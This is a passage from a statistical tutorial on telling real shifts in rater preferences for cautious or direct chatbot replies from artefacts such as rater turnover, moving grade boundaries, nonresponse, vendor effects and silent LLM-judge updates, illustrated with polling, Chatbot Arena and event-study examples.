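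Repeats that span the event can then reveal the shift. If raters keep guessing 20% of the time, the company's rise from 50% to 60% requires at least one in eight firm preferences to switch to caution. If exactly one in eight switch, agreement across the event falls to 74%, while agreement within a week stays at 82%. Reversals within a week are balanced, with 9% of repeats going from direct to cautious and 9% going the other way. Across the event, 18% go from direct to cautious and 8% go the other way. With 400 independent repeats, that ten-point difference would be about four standard errors.

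### Moving grade boundaries

Ratings can also change because raters move the boundaries between grades. On a five-grade scale with boundaries $c_1$ to $c_4$, an ordinal model gives the probability that reply $i$ receives grade $k$ or lower in week $t$ as

$$P(\text{grade} \le k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_t\,[\,c_k(t)-u_i(t)\,]}}.$$

Raising every boundary by the same amount looks like a general fall in approval, as does a stricter threshold when there is only one. But moving just one of several boundaries can look like a change of opinion about particular replies. The table shows average grades for three replies whose scores never change, with boundaries that start at −2, −1, 1 and 2.

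| Score of the reply | Average grade before | All boundaries raised by 0.5 | Top boundary raised by 1 | Sensitivity halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.17 | 3.89 | 3.93 | 3.82 |
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.70 | 2.93 | 3.00 |
| −2 | 1.83 | 1.60 | 1.82 | 2.18 |

Suppose the first row is a cautious reply and the second a direct one. If new guidelines reserve the top grade for perfect replies, the cautious reply's lead falls from 1.17 grades to 1.00. A chart of average grades would make it look as if people had come to value caution less.

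Anchor items let the analyst measure the boundaries between grades. The analyst holds each anchor reply's score fixed across weeks and lets the boundaries vary, so the model attributes any change in the anchors' grades to the boundaries or the sensitivity. The other replies' scores can then change relative to those boundaries. With 200 anchor grades a week, the standard error of a shift common to all the boundaries is about 0.13. The anchors must cover the whole range of quality, because mediocre replies rarely receive the top grade and so provide little information about its boundary.

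Noise produces a different pattern, in which the average grades for good and bad replies move towards the middle while individual grades spread out. When sensitivity halves, the middle reply's average stays at 3.00, but the proportion of ones and fives rises from 24% to 54%. The company should therefore keep the full distribution of grades for each anchor, not just the average.

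## Telling a shift from rater turnover

Turnover can produce the company's whole jump if its 70% and 40% groups swap their amounts of work. When the 70% group goes from a third of the comparisons to two thirds, the cautious share goes from

$$\tfrac13 \times 70\% + \tfrac23 \times 40\% = 50\% \qquad\text{to}\qquad \tfrac23 \times 70\% + \tfrac13 \times 40\% = 60\%,$$

although nobody has changed their mind. The change is abrupt, and it raises the log-odds of the anchor pairs much as a shift would, so the tests for drift and rater noise do not catch it.

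An analyst who knows the groups can split any change in the total into two parts. Let $w_g$ be the fraction of comparisons that group $g$ makes and $p_g$ its cautious share, with primes for the later period. Then

$$\bar p' - \bar p = \sum_g (w'_g - w_g)\,\frac{p_g + p'_g}{2} \;+\; \sum_g (p'_g - p_g)\,\frac{w_g + w'_g}{2}.$$

The left-hand sum is the effect of turnover, and the right-hand sum is the effect of changes within groups. For the swap, turnover accounts for all ten points. If the 70% group's contribution had risen only to half, and both groups had become five points more cautious, the total would still have risen from 50% to 60%, but turnover and changes within groups would each account for five points.

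The formula also limits how large a shift turnover can explain. If two groups of raters differ by 30 points, a third of the work has to pass from one to the other to move the overall rate by ten points. If they differ by ten points, all of it has to. When only 5% of the work passed to new raters, turnover can explain at most five points, even if they always choose caution and the old raters never did.

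Turnover can shift the cautious share even when raters don't fall into distinct groups. If answers by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, individual raters' cautious shares have a standard deviation of about 16 points. Two panels of 20 raters from the same population will then typically differ by about five points, no matter how many comparisons each rater makes. Replacing the whole panel would produce a jump of ten points or more in either direction by chance about one time in twenty.

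Grouping raters can also hide turnover within each group. If a vendor replaces half its staff, its cautious share may rise even if no individual rater has become more cautious. The finest grouping is by individual rater.

### A separate effect for each rater

The simplest model of this kind gives rater $r$ in week $t$ log-odds of choosing caution of

$$a_r + \Delta\,s_t,$$

where $a_r$ is the rater's own level, $s_t$ is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards, and $\Delta$ is the shift. With fixed effects, every $a_r$ is a free parameter. A rater who worked only before the event, or only after it, then provides no information about $\Delta$, because $a_r$ can take whatever value fits that person's answers. The estimate comes entirely from raters who worked on both sides, and it assumes that their levels would have stayed constant without the event.

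With rater fixed effects, maximum likelihood overestimates $\Delta$ when each rater gives few answers. The overestimate is about 5% with 20 answers per rater, but with one answer before the event and one after it, the estimate is twice the true value. In the two-answer case, the analyst can instead count the raters who switched from direct to cautious and divide by the number who switched the other way. The logarithm of this ratio estimates $\Delta$ without the bias.

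The estimated shift in log-odds may also look too large next to the change in the overall share. Suppose half the raters pick caution 90% of the time, the other half pick it 10% of the time, and everyone's log-odds rise by 0.405. The two groups' shares become 93% and 14%, so the overall share rises from 50% to only about 54%. Both the log-odds shift and the smaller change in the overall share are correct, and the company should report the change in percentage points alongside the log-odds.

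Random effects treat the $a_r$ as draws from a single normal distribution, as in the earlier hierarchical model, so raters who worked only before or only after the shock also contribute to the estimate of the shift. This causes errors when new raters differ from those who left.

Suppose 15 of the 20 raters leave at the event and their replacements are 13.3 points more cautious, while the five who stay do not change. The overall figure rises by ten points, although the true shift is zero. If each rater makes 400 comparisons in each period they work, the random-effects estimate of the shift is about 0.9 points, because the change among the five continuing raters is measured precisely enough to outweigh the difference between leavers and newcomers. If each makes only 20, the model weights that change and that difference equally, and the estimate is 6.7 points. A fixed-effects estimate would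 be zero on average in both cases, but with a standard error of about seven points in the second.

The company can keep the random effects and avoid most of the error by fitting a separate average level for each of three groups: raters who left, raters who stayed and raters who joined. The estimate of $\Delta$ then depends on the raters who stayed, as it does with fixed effects, and the three averages show whether recruitment changed.

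### The raters who stayed

A comparison of continuing raters describes only those who stayed, and sometimes the reaction to the event decides who leaves.

Suppose the event makes a quarter of the raters 20 points more cautious, makes another quarter 20 points less cautious, and leaves the rest unchanged. The average shift is zero. If the raters who became less cautious then quit because they dislike the new mood of the project, the remaining raters show an average rise of 6.7 points. These raters' individual changes are real, and a rater-effects model would estimate them correctly, but their average does not describe the original panel.

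The company can calculate how much the missing raters could affect the result. Suppose 16 of 20 raters stay and become ten points more cautious, and the four who left had picked the cautious answer 50% of the time. Those four could now pick it anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, so the average change for the whole panel lies between −2 and 18 points. Paying the four to do one more batch of comparisons would narrow this range far more than collecting thousands of extra answers from the 16.

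Experience on the job also remains a possible explanation for a jump if all the continuing raters started on the same date.

### Reweighting to a fixed population

Reweighting uses all the raters and doesn't require any of them to have worked both before and after the swap. Each week, the analyst calculates the cautious share within each group and averages these shares using fixed weights. With weights of one third for the 70% group and two thirds for the 40% group, the company's 60% goes back to 50%. But after the swap, the 40% group makes only 133 of the 400 weekly comparisons while having two thirds of the weight, so the standard error rises from 2.4 to 3.0 points.

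Grouping people by many characteristics leaves few or no people in most groups. Pollsters therefore use multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP). They fit a regression that predicts answers from characteristics such as age, sex and education and pulls the estimates for small categories towards the average. They then average the predictions, weighting each group by its known size in the population.

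Both methods assume that, within a group, people who answer have the same preferences as people who do not. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) warns that online samples may well break this assumption, because taking part can depend on the opinion being measured. It adds that few methods can correct for this.

Reweighting by the wrong groups can also hide a real shift. Suppose the company asks raters each week whether AI advice worries them. Worried raters pick caution 70% of the time and the others 40% of the time, and the event raises the worried fraction from one third to two thirds. The arithmetic is the same as for the swap, but here a third of the raters have changed their minds. Results reweighted to the old fraction of worried raters would show no change. The company should reweight only by characteristics that it recorded before the event, or that the event could not alter,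 such as age.

### Events that change who answers

A news story can change who takes part as well as what people think. Suppose each person firmly prefers one kind of reply, and let $\rho$ be the response rate of people who prefer caution divided by that of people who prefer directness. The observed share is then

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{obs}}}{1-p_{\text{obs}}} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln\rho.$$

Suppose the share of people who prefer caution stays at 50% after the event, but the event makes them 1.5 times as likely to answer as the others. The observed share preferring caution is then 60%. If the same is true within every age group and country, reweighting by age and country does not remove any of the increase.

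When $\rho$ stays constant, $\ln\rho$ cancels from the difference in log-odds between the two periods. With $\rho = 0.6$, a real shift from 50% to 60% appears as a rise from 37.5% to 47.4%, but the change in log-odds is still 0.405. The company can therefore detect a shift with unrepresentative raters, as long as they are unrepresentative in the same way throughout.

Elections allow analysts to measure $\rho$ because the true result becomes known. Metrick and Wang (2026), in *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data*, studied the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey of American voters, for the presidential elections of 2020 and 2024. In 2020, Republican voters appeared in the sample at about 0.6 times the odds of Democratic voters. An MRP estimate that adjusted for age, gender, race, education and the previous election's results still understated the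 Republican share by 16 to 18 points in the average congressional district, in both years. (The estimate did not use the survey's own design weights, which account for about 62% of the selection on the log-odds scale.)

Metrick and Wang then fitted a two-parameter correction (a shift and a stretch of the log-odds) to the 2020 results and applied it unchanged to 2024. The corrected 95% ranges contained the actual result in 98.2% of the 436 districts. The remaining errors included a 1.7-point change in the overall level. The bias was therefore large but fairly stable over four years. The company has no election to calibrate against, and $\rho$ could change in the week after a shock even though it was stable between two elections.

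### Apparent swings after a debate

The best evidence that $\rho$ can change within days comes from the 2012 American presidential election. Barack Obama led Mitt Romney by about four points in mid-September. After the first debate on 3 October, which most commentators thought Obama had lost, Romney led in nine of the twelve polls in the following week. In *The Mythical Swing Voter*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016) argue that most of this swing came from a change in who answered the polls.

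Their first clue was how respondents remembered voting in 2008. In Pew Research Center polls, Obama's support among registered voters fell from 51% in September to 46% just after the debate. But the share who remembered voting for him in 2008 also fell, from 47% to 42%, while the share who remembered voting for his opponent John McCain rose from 32% to 37%. Across polling organisations, Obama's support tended to fall when the share of respondents who called themselves Democrats fell.

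This could mean that more Republicans were answering, or that the debate changed how people described their party and remembered their old vote. Pew interviewed different people each time, so its polls cannot separate the two explanations.

Gelman and colleagues therefore used a panel on the Xbox gaming platform, where users could answer a short poll on any day. The panel recorded each person's demographics, party, ideology and 2008 vote at the first interview. The analysis covers 336,805 interviews with 83,283 people, all of whom had answered at least once before the debate. Respondents were very unlike the electorate (93% were men, and 66% were aged 18 to 29), but there were enough of them to estimate preferences for small groups.

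The study first used MRP to adjust only for sex, race, age, education and state (6,528 groups), and estimated a six-point drop in Obama's support in the four days after the debate, much like the drop in the published polls. When it also adjusted for party, ideology and past vote (176,256 groups), the estimated drop shrank to between two and three points. Democrats had become less likely to answer than Republicans with the same demographics, but by the third debate on 22 October, as many Democrats were taking part as before the first.

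Because the panel recorded party and past vote before the debate, the adjustment could not erase a real change, whereas reweighting by current worry would. The adjustment still assumes that, among people with the same demographics, party, ideology and past vote, those who answered on a given day resembled those who did not. It would miss the change if Obama supporters who became discouraged after the debate were less likely both to answer and to remain supporters, as might have happened.

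Two further comparisons make that less of a concern. Among the 12,425 people who answered in both the week before and the week after the debate, adjusted estimates put the share who changed their answer in any way at 3%, with 0.5% switching from Obama to Romney and 0.2% from Romney to Obama. This comparison excludes anyone who stopped answering. The second comparison is with the RAND American Life Panel, which polled a fixed panel of 3,666 people each week, paid them two dollars per interview and got a response rate of about 80%. Its estimate of Obama's share of the two-party vote fell only as far as 51%, while Pew's fell from 55% to 48%. The RAND figures are seven-day averages, which would blur a sudden drop but not hide one that lasted for weeks.

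The result is convincing for that election, but it does not imply that apparent shifts in preference are usually artefacts, because most American voters have firm party loyalties and few raters have equally firm views about a chatbot's tone. Adjusting for demographics still reproduced almost all of the false swing, so a company whose raters choose their own tasks should record the raters' leanings before any event, for example from their first 50 comparisons, and reweight by those.

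### A shock that brought in new respondents

The murder of George Floyd seems to have changed both participation and opinion in an online budget survey in Austin, Texas. In May 2020 the city was asking residents how they would redistribute its budget among 11 services without cutting any by more than 5%. A Minneapolis police officer murdered Floyd on 25 May. Daily responses had often been far below 100, but rose to more than 1,000 between 31 May and 6 June. The new responses overwhelmingly favoured cutting the police budget.

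Gelauff and Goel (2023), in *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout*, conclude that opinion changed. They found that shifts in the respondents' demographics could not explain the swing, but the 2012 study shows that this rules out few of the differences in who responded. A resident who already wanted to cut the police budget had a new reason to respond, whatever their age or race.

Their other evidence is stronger. The city repeated the exercise in 2021 with 1,237 respondents, whose demographics resembled those of the people who answered before the murder. Support for further cuts persisted, which would be surprising if the swing had come only from a brief surge of activists. Respondents to a follow-up survey also reported whether their opinion of police funding had changed over the previous two years, and their answers suggested a real change.

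Neither source is conclusive. Gelauff and Goel acknowledge that the 2021 respondents had also chosen to take part and were starting from a different budget. People can misremember their old opinions as well. Gelauff and Goel are probably right about the direction of the change, but without repeated answers from the same people it is hard to tell how much of the swing came from people changing their minds.

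### Vendor effects

Polling organisations differ in whom they reach and how they ask, so their results differ even on the same day. Forecasters call these persistent differences house effects and estimate them together with the movement of opinion. The model in Han, Gelman and Vehtari (2026), in *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling*, which they developed with *The Economist*, gives the expected log-odds of supporting the Democrat in poll $i$ of a single state as

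$$\mu_{t} + e + \alpha_{\text{house}} + \alpha_{\text{mode}} + \alpha_{\text{population}} + \iota_i\,b_t + \sigma\varepsilon_i.$$

Opinion $\mu_t$ follows a random walk, and $e$ is an error shared by all polls in the state. The other bias terms are the same kinds as in the forecasting model Cademartori examined. The three $\alpha$ terms are constant effects of the pollster, the method and the population sampled. The term $b_t$ is the time-varying error from differences in response between the parties, and $\iota_i$ indicates which polls $b_t$ affects. The last term is noise specific to the poll.

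The company's vendors play the role of the houses. Suppose the 40% group works for one vendor and the 70% group for another, and both work throughout the 40 weeks. A model with a common trend and a constant effect for each vendor would attribute the 30-point difference to the vendors, and would find no shift when the second vendor takes over more of the work. The model can be fitted without rater identifiers, which vendors do not always share.

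The method needs vendors whose work overlaps in time, for the same reason the company needs some raters who continue through the event. It also assumes that each vendor's effect stays constant, so a vendor that replaces its raters in week 21 will create an apparent shift.

An error common to all vendors is harder to deal with. If worried people log on in greater numbers at every vendor after a news story, the shared error changes at the same time as opinion would, and comparing vendors cannot separate the two. Similarly, Han and colleagues point out that the size of an error shared by all polls in an election campaign cannot be determined from the polls alone. Their model assumes that this error is zero on average, with some uncertainty around that.

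Only the election result resolves the ambiguity. Tierney and Volfovsky treat it as a single direct observation of opinion, and estimate that polls overstated Democratic support by about two points in the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. Oversimplified models of opinion inflate the estimated extra variance of polls and also distort the estimated bias. When a model allowed opinion to move only in a straight line, the polls in some states appeared to favour one candidate or the other depending on how many days of polling the analysis included. With a random walk, the estimates hardly depended on the number of days. The company's estimates of vendor effects could be distorted in the same way if opinion jumped while the division of work between vendors was changing.

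As a substitute for the election result, the company can keep one vendor with a fixed list of raters who each make a fixed number of comparisons, so that news cannot change who participates or how much. If the share jumps at the open vendors but not at this one, turnover is the likely cause. The RAND panel served the same purpose in 2012.

### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Chen and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena without a fixed panel, but they had unchanged items and a rough identifier for each voter. A visitor to the site writes a prompt, sees two anonymous replies, and can vote for the better one, a tie, or "both are bad". The study uses 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change.

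The "both are bad" option makes each vote an absolute judgment as well as a comparison. In the paper's model, a voter rejects both replies when the better one falls below the voter's own threshold. The main analysis is a regression with a separate constant for each pair of models, so it measures how verdicts on the same pair change over time. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18). Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, and the share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

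The choice between the two replies was more stable than the use of "both are bad". From January to August 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner had no trend (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13), while "both are bad" rose by 1.91 points a month. This stability applies only to the later period, because the stronger model's share had fallen by as much as nine points during 2023, when the site had few votes and few models. It is also weak evidence about caution and directness, since voters may agree about which of two models is more capable and still disagree about tone.

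Chen and colleagues tested several other explanations before attributing the rise in "both are bad" to the voters. The table shows the monthly rise under some of these tests.

| Possible cause | Test | Rise per month, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | Control for language, code, mathematics and seven measures of difficulty | 1.63 |
| Harder prompts | Only easy English prompts with a single turn | 1.30 |
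| Changes in how companies ran the models | Only dated versions from OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.41 |
| Changes in how companies ran the models | Only models with published weights | 2.12 |
| Changes in how companies ran the models | Only models whose replies stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Changes to the website | Only trends between the 11 major changes to the page | 2.61 |
| Changes to the website | Only trends between all 56 changes | 1.03 |

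The rise persists in every test, though its size varies. The public data do not include the prompt text, so the controls for difficulty rely on labels that a language model assigned afterwards. Differences in the prompts that these labels miss could explain the whole trend only if they mattered many times more than the measured ones, at least under the paper's preferred assumptions.

Turnover was a serious possibility, because voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024 and the site's early users may have been enthusiasts. If new, more critical voters had caused the rise, it should disappear when each voter is compared only with themselves. Among the 24,508 identifiers with votes at least a month apart, the rise within identifiers was still 1.90 points a month (standard error 0.13). When the same identifier judged the same pair of models, the rise was 2.30 points, though this estimate comes from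 only 11,642 votes and has a standard error of 0.68.

However, the identifiers derive from network addresses, so one identifier may represent everyone in an office or a university, and one person may have several. Some turnover could therefore be hidden behind an unchanging identifier, but this probably does not explain the result. If individuals never changed and only some of the turnover happened behind shared addresses, the rise within identifiers should be smaller than the overall rise of 1.71, but it is slightly larger. Without the most active 1% of identifiers, which are the most likely to be shared, the rise within identifiers is 1.83. The identifiers in this comparison cast only 29% of the votes, though, and people who keep returning to the site may differ from those who visit once.

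Chen and colleagues also compared first votes. On the same pair of models, an identifier's first vote was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later that it appeared. They suggest that newcomers had already got used to better AI elsewhere. But they acknowledge that later arrivals may be different kinds of people, and the result would look the same if the site had begun to attract sceptics. The evidence against turnover as the sole cause comes from the repeated votes.

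For each of 18 models with enough votes, the study then used pairs without that model as anchors. It estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" verdicts from these pairs and subtracted it from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A platform could therefore correct absolute judgments without knowing why they had changed. The correction would work equally well if harsher voters had replaced the original ones, as long as the new voters were harsher on all models, so its success does not help identify the cause.

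The main finding is a drift that no outside event caused, but the data also contain one abrupt change that could involve turnover. On 7 August 2024, when a new model from OpenAI appeared on the site, "both are bad" jumped by 8.7 points on unchanged pairs and daily votes rose from about 5,800 to 7,500. If the extra votes, 23% of the new total, all came from newcomers and existing voters did not change, the newcomers would have to choose "both are bad" about 38 points more often than the existing voters. This difference is very large, so either more voters were replaced than the totals suggest or the existing voters became harsher too. Comparing returning identifiers with new ones in that week would help separate these explanations. The drift does not depend on the jump, because it is still 1.56 points a month without that week.

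### When the rater is a language model

Developers also use language models as raters, and an update can replace such a rater overnight without changing its name. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations the same questions about American policy twice a day for 30 days and found three changes in the underlying services. On 27 September, when Mistral moved the account to a new version of its chatbot, the average confidence of the chatbot's judgments of presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale, and every daily average after the move was below every one before it.

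Another change left even less evidence. On five days in mid-September, Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral judgments at both settings tested, then returned to normal on the day its successor came out. Vasilyev could not establish the cause.

If a model makes a fifth of the company's comparisons and an update raises its cautious share from 30% to 80%, the overall cautious share rises by ten percentage points. A within-rater comparison that identifies the model by its product name would count this rise as a real change in a continuing rater. The company should use fixed versions where the provider offers them and give each version its own identifier. Because a provider may not announce a change, the company should also have the model judge a set of anchor pairs every day.

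## Tying a shift to a particular event

Suppose the company has ruled out drift, rater noise and turnover, so raters did come to prefer caution in week 21. A news story about a chatbot that gave harmful medical advice broke the weekend before. The story may or may not have caused the shift, and the evidence needed to tell depends partly on how the company arrived at that date.

### Fixed dates and searched dates

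If the company named the date before looking at the data, it makes a single comparison between the weeks before and the weeks after. At the usual 5% level, the difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the company instead tries all 39 possible dates and keeps the one with the largest difference, that difference will exceed 1.96 standard errors more than a third of the time even when nothing changed. Raising the threshold to about 3 standard errors brings the rate of false findings back to 5%.

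The company's ten-point jump is almost 13 standard errors if answers are independent, so it passes either test. A two-point rise would be about 2.5 standard errors, which is enough for a date named in advance but not for one found by searching. The threshold for a short list of dates named in advance falls between those two, at about 2.6 standard errors for five dates.

The higher threshold corrects for searching through dates, but not for searching through the news afterwards, as people usually do. Suppose ten stories that might have affected raters appeared at random during the 40 weeks, and the company accepts any story within a week of the break. A break at a random date would then match at least one story 54% of the time. The direction of the shift rarely rules a story out, because a scandal could make people want more caution or tire of warnings. The basketball analyses had the same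 weakness. To avoid it, the company should write down the event, its date, the pairs it should affect and the expected direction before anyone sees the results.

Fixing the date protects against chance but not against drift. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández point out in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design* that many arbitrary dates will show a significant difference if the outcome is following a trend.

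### Interviews just before and just after

Muñoz and colleagues describe a design that uses unexpected events that occur while a survey is under way. The difference between the average answers of respondents interviewed before the event and those interviewed after it estimates the event's effect. This requires two main assumptions. Excludability means that the interview date affects the answers only through the event. Ignorability means that whether someone is interviewed before or after the event is unrelated to what they would have said in either case.

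Excludability fails if something else happens at the same time, if opinion was already drifting, or if someone chose the date with public opinion in mind, as a newspaper might when it decides when to publish a scandal. Reactions to the event cause a milder problem. After a terrorist attack, the government makes statements and the opposition supports or criticises it, so the estimate combines the effects of the attack and these reactions.

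Ignorability can fail even when the event was unexpected, because surveys do not reach people in random order. In the 2014 round of the European Social Survey, people who took more attempts to contact were interviewed significantly later in 18 of 21 countries. *Nonrandom Timing, Biased Inference?* warns that if interviewers move from region to region, the people interviewed before and after the event may come from different places. A rating vendor that works through one country at a time would create the same problem. The event can also change who answers, as the first 2012 presidential debate did.

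Muñoz and colleagues apply the design to the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo on 7 January 2015, which happened while the survey was running in France. Satisfaction with the government, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 0.88 higher among people interviewed after the attack. But they were also younger, more educated, harder to reach and less likely to support the governing party. Keeping only interviews within 20 days of the attack removed most of these differences and cut the sample from 1,867 people to 310. After further weighting to balance the groups and an adjustment for region, the estimate was 1.07. The differences in who answered therefore don't seem to explain the rise.

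They also reviewed 44 published studies that used the design. The table shows how many ran some of the checks they recommend.

| Check | Sign of a problem | Studies that ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the two groups' characteristics | They differ in age, education or region | 33 |
| Try several window lengths | The effect disappears close to the event | 17 |
| Test outcomes the event should not affect | They change too | 13 |
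| Inspect the trend before the event | Answers were already moving | 11 |
| Test the same dates in other years, or other places | A similar change appears there | 9 |
| Analyse non-response | Different people refuse after the event | 8 |
| Test false dates before the event | They also show an effect | 6 |

Most studies checked whether the two groups were alike, but only a quarter looked at the earlier trend. In rating data, which a company may collect for months, that trend is at least as great a danger as a difference between the groups.

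A shorter window reduces the influence of drift but discards data. Suppose the cautious share drifts up by 0.25 points a week. Comparing the 20 weeks before the event with the 20 weeks after it adds 5 points of drift to the estimate, which has a standard error of 0.8 points. With three weeks on each side, drift adds only 0.75 points, but the standard error rises to 2.0 points.

Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, express the bias of a before-and-after comparison as the sum of four parts: differences in who answers, other changes over time, anticipation, and differences in misreporting. They argue that few events are wholly expected or unexpected. People know when a match or a debate will take place, but not how it will end. To define the effect of a debate, the analyst has to specify the alternative to it. If the alternative is that the debate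 was postponed at the last minute, anticipation causes no bias, because the build-up would have happened anyway. But if the alternative is that the debate was never scheduled, answers given during the build-up are already affected.

Misreporting matters to the company. After a scandal, some raters may pick the cautious reply because it seems responsible, even though they would still rather receive the direct one.

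### Pairs the event should not touch

A short window does not help with other changes made on the same weekend. For those, the company needs a comparison series, meaning answers that the other changes would affect but the event would not. Suppose the pair that rose from 50% to 60% concerns a medical question, and the company also collects 400 comparisons a week on a cooking question, again with a cautious and a direct reply. The cautious share on the cooking pair rises from 50% to 54% in week 21. Subtracting one change from the other gives

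$$\ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} - \ln\frac{0.54}{0.46} = 0.405 - 0.160 = 0.245.$$

If the medical pair had moved only as much as the cooking pair, its cautious share would have reached 54%, so the story accounts for six of the ten points. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, is less precise than a before-and-after comparison because the cooking pair has sampling error too. If all the answers are independent, the standard error is 0.045 instead of 0.032. But if the same raters judge both pairs, anything that moves their log-odds equally on both cancels out.

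The subtraction assumes that, without the story, both pairs would have moved by the same amount in log-odds. The choice of scale matters if the pairs start at different levels. Suppose the cooking pair had risen from 80% to 84%. This is also four points, so subtracting percentages would still attribute six points to the story. In log-odds, the cooking pair's rise is 0.272. The same rise would have taken the medical pair to almost 57%, leaving only about three points for the story. The company should choose comparison pairs with similar starting shares, or at least choose the scale before seeing the results.

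The comparison also fails if the story affects the cooking pair. Reading about bad medical advice might make people want more warnings in recipes, and the subtraction would then remove part of the real effect. The story's effect on the medical pair is 0.245 if it caused none of the cooking pair's rise, and 0.405 if it caused all of it. A comparison pair on a more distant subject would be less exposed to the story but might react differently to a new interface or new raters.

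Other causes, such as new guidelines on medical questions or a vendor starting to recruit nurses, may affect only the medical pair. Muñoz and colleagues recommend comparison outcomes that are as similar as possible to the affected one except in their exposure to the event. They acknowledge that passing this test does not rule out another cause.

### Predicting the weeks after the event

With several comparison pairs, the company has to decide how much weight each one deserves. Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, estimate the weights from the period before the event. In its simplest form, their model is

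$$y_t = \mu_t + \beta^\top x_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $y_t$ is the medical pair's log-odds in week $t$, $x_t$ holds the log-odds of the comparison pairs, $\beta$ holds their weights, and $\mu_t$ is a level that follows a random walk. The analyst can add a trend or seasonal terms. The company fits the model to weeks 1 to 20, then uses the comparison pairs' actual values in weeks 21 to 40 to predict what the medical pair's log-odds would have been without the story. The estimated effect in each week is the observed value minus the prediction.

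A "spike-and-slab" prior, which gives each weight some probability of being exactly zero, lets the method average over different sets of comparison pairs. This reduces overfitting, but with only 20 weeks of data before the event, the company should still include only a few well-chosen pairs.

The uncertainty in the estimated effect grows with time since the event. With the earlier variance of 0.0004 a week and no comparison pairs, the standard error of the effect is 0.11 in week 21 and 0.14 in week 40. Averaging the effect over the first four weeks reduces the standard error to 0.07. Averaging over all 20 weeks gives the same figure, because the later weeks add comparisons but their predictions are less certain. Good comparison pairs slow the growth in uncertainty by explaining movements that the model would otherwise attribute to the random walk.

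Brodersen and colleagues at Google tested the method on an advertising campaign that ran in 95 of 190 American market areas, chosen at random within pairs of areas with similar sales. A conventional analysis had found 84,700 extra visits to the advertiser's website. The table shows their model's estimates when the areas with advertising are treated as a single series.

| Series analysed | Comparison series | Estimated increase | 95% interval |
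|---|---|---|---|
| Areas with advertising | Areas without advertising | 88,400 visits (22%) | 13% to 30% |
| Areas with advertising | Web searches related to the industry | 85,900 visits (21%) | 12% to 30% |
| Areas without advertising | Web searches related to the industry | 2% | −6% to 10% |

The second row is the most relevant to the company because it uses no untreated areas. Brodersen and colleagues conclude that the model made the original experiment unnecessary. That conclusion is too strong, because it rests on one campaign with a large effect, and nothing else seems to have happened to the advertiser at the same time. An unrelated event in the first week of the campaign could have distorted the result in the second row, but the experiment would have cancelled it out.

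In their simulations, with six months of data after the event, the model detected most effects that raised the series by 25% but missed about 90% of those that raised it by 1%. Its estimates also became much less accurate when the typical step of a random walk underlying the data tripled 90 days after the event. The method assumes that the relation between the series stays the same after the event, which is doubtful if the event also disrupts how people use the product.

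### Placebo dates

The company can test any of these methods on dates when nothing happened. Muñoz and colleagues suggest placing a false event at the midpoint of the period before the real one. If the cautious share had been climbing steadily from 50% to 60% over the 40 weeks, the average would be 2.6 points higher in weeks 11 to 20 than in weeks 1 to 10. The standard error is 1.1 points, so the test would detect the drift only 63% of the time. With 20 new raters a week and correlated answers, that would fall to 27%. Finding no effect at the false event is therefore weak evidence against drift.

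A more thorough version tries many placebo dates and checks whether the change at the real date is unusually large. If the company compares four weeks on either side of each date, the first 20 weeks contain 13 placebo dates. Even if the real date shows the largest change of the 14, the p-value is 1/14, or about 7%. The 13 windows also overlap heavily, so they provide less information than 13 separate tests. More quiet weeks or more unrelated pairs would help. If the medical pair's jump is larger than those of 19 similar but unrelated pairs, the p-value is 5%.

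Brodersen and colleagues use hypothetical past events for planning. The width of the uncertainty around the estimated effects of these events shows how large an effect would have to be to be detectable. The company could calculate this size before deciding how many comparisons to buy.

### Steps, pulses and decays

An event can change preferences permanently, for a few weeks, or by an amount that fades. The table gives the cautious share under four possible shapes of the effect, all starting with the company's jump of 0.405 in log-odds.

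| Shape of the effect | Week 21 | Week 25 | Week 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Pulse of four weeks | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Decay with a half-life of four weeks | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| Decay with the same half-life to half the original effect | 60% | 58% | 55% |

All four predict the same data in week 21, so no method can tell them apart that week. Distinguishing the step from the complete decay takes about ten weeks of later data, if answers are independent and the company requires a difference of 10 in twice the log-likelihood. With correlated answers from 20 new raters a week, it takes about 23 weeks, which is more than the company has. Slower decay is even harder to recognise: with a half-life of 20 weeks, the difference would reach only about 7 by week 40, even if answers were independent.

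The company should therefore claim that the shift has lasted only as of a stated date, for example by reporting how much of the original effect remained in the last four weeks. An average over the whole period after the event can mislead. In the table's complete-decay case, the 20-week average is about three points, although the effect began at ten and had almost disappeared by the end.

Effects can also build slowly. In the advertising study, the increase in visits peaked about three weeks into the six-week campaign and faded about a week after it ended. Muñoz and colleagues warn that a narrow window can miss a slow effect like this. If the model has a separate effect for each week, the modeler doesn't have to choose a shape in advance, but each weekly estimate is much less precise.

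### The same people before and after a disaster

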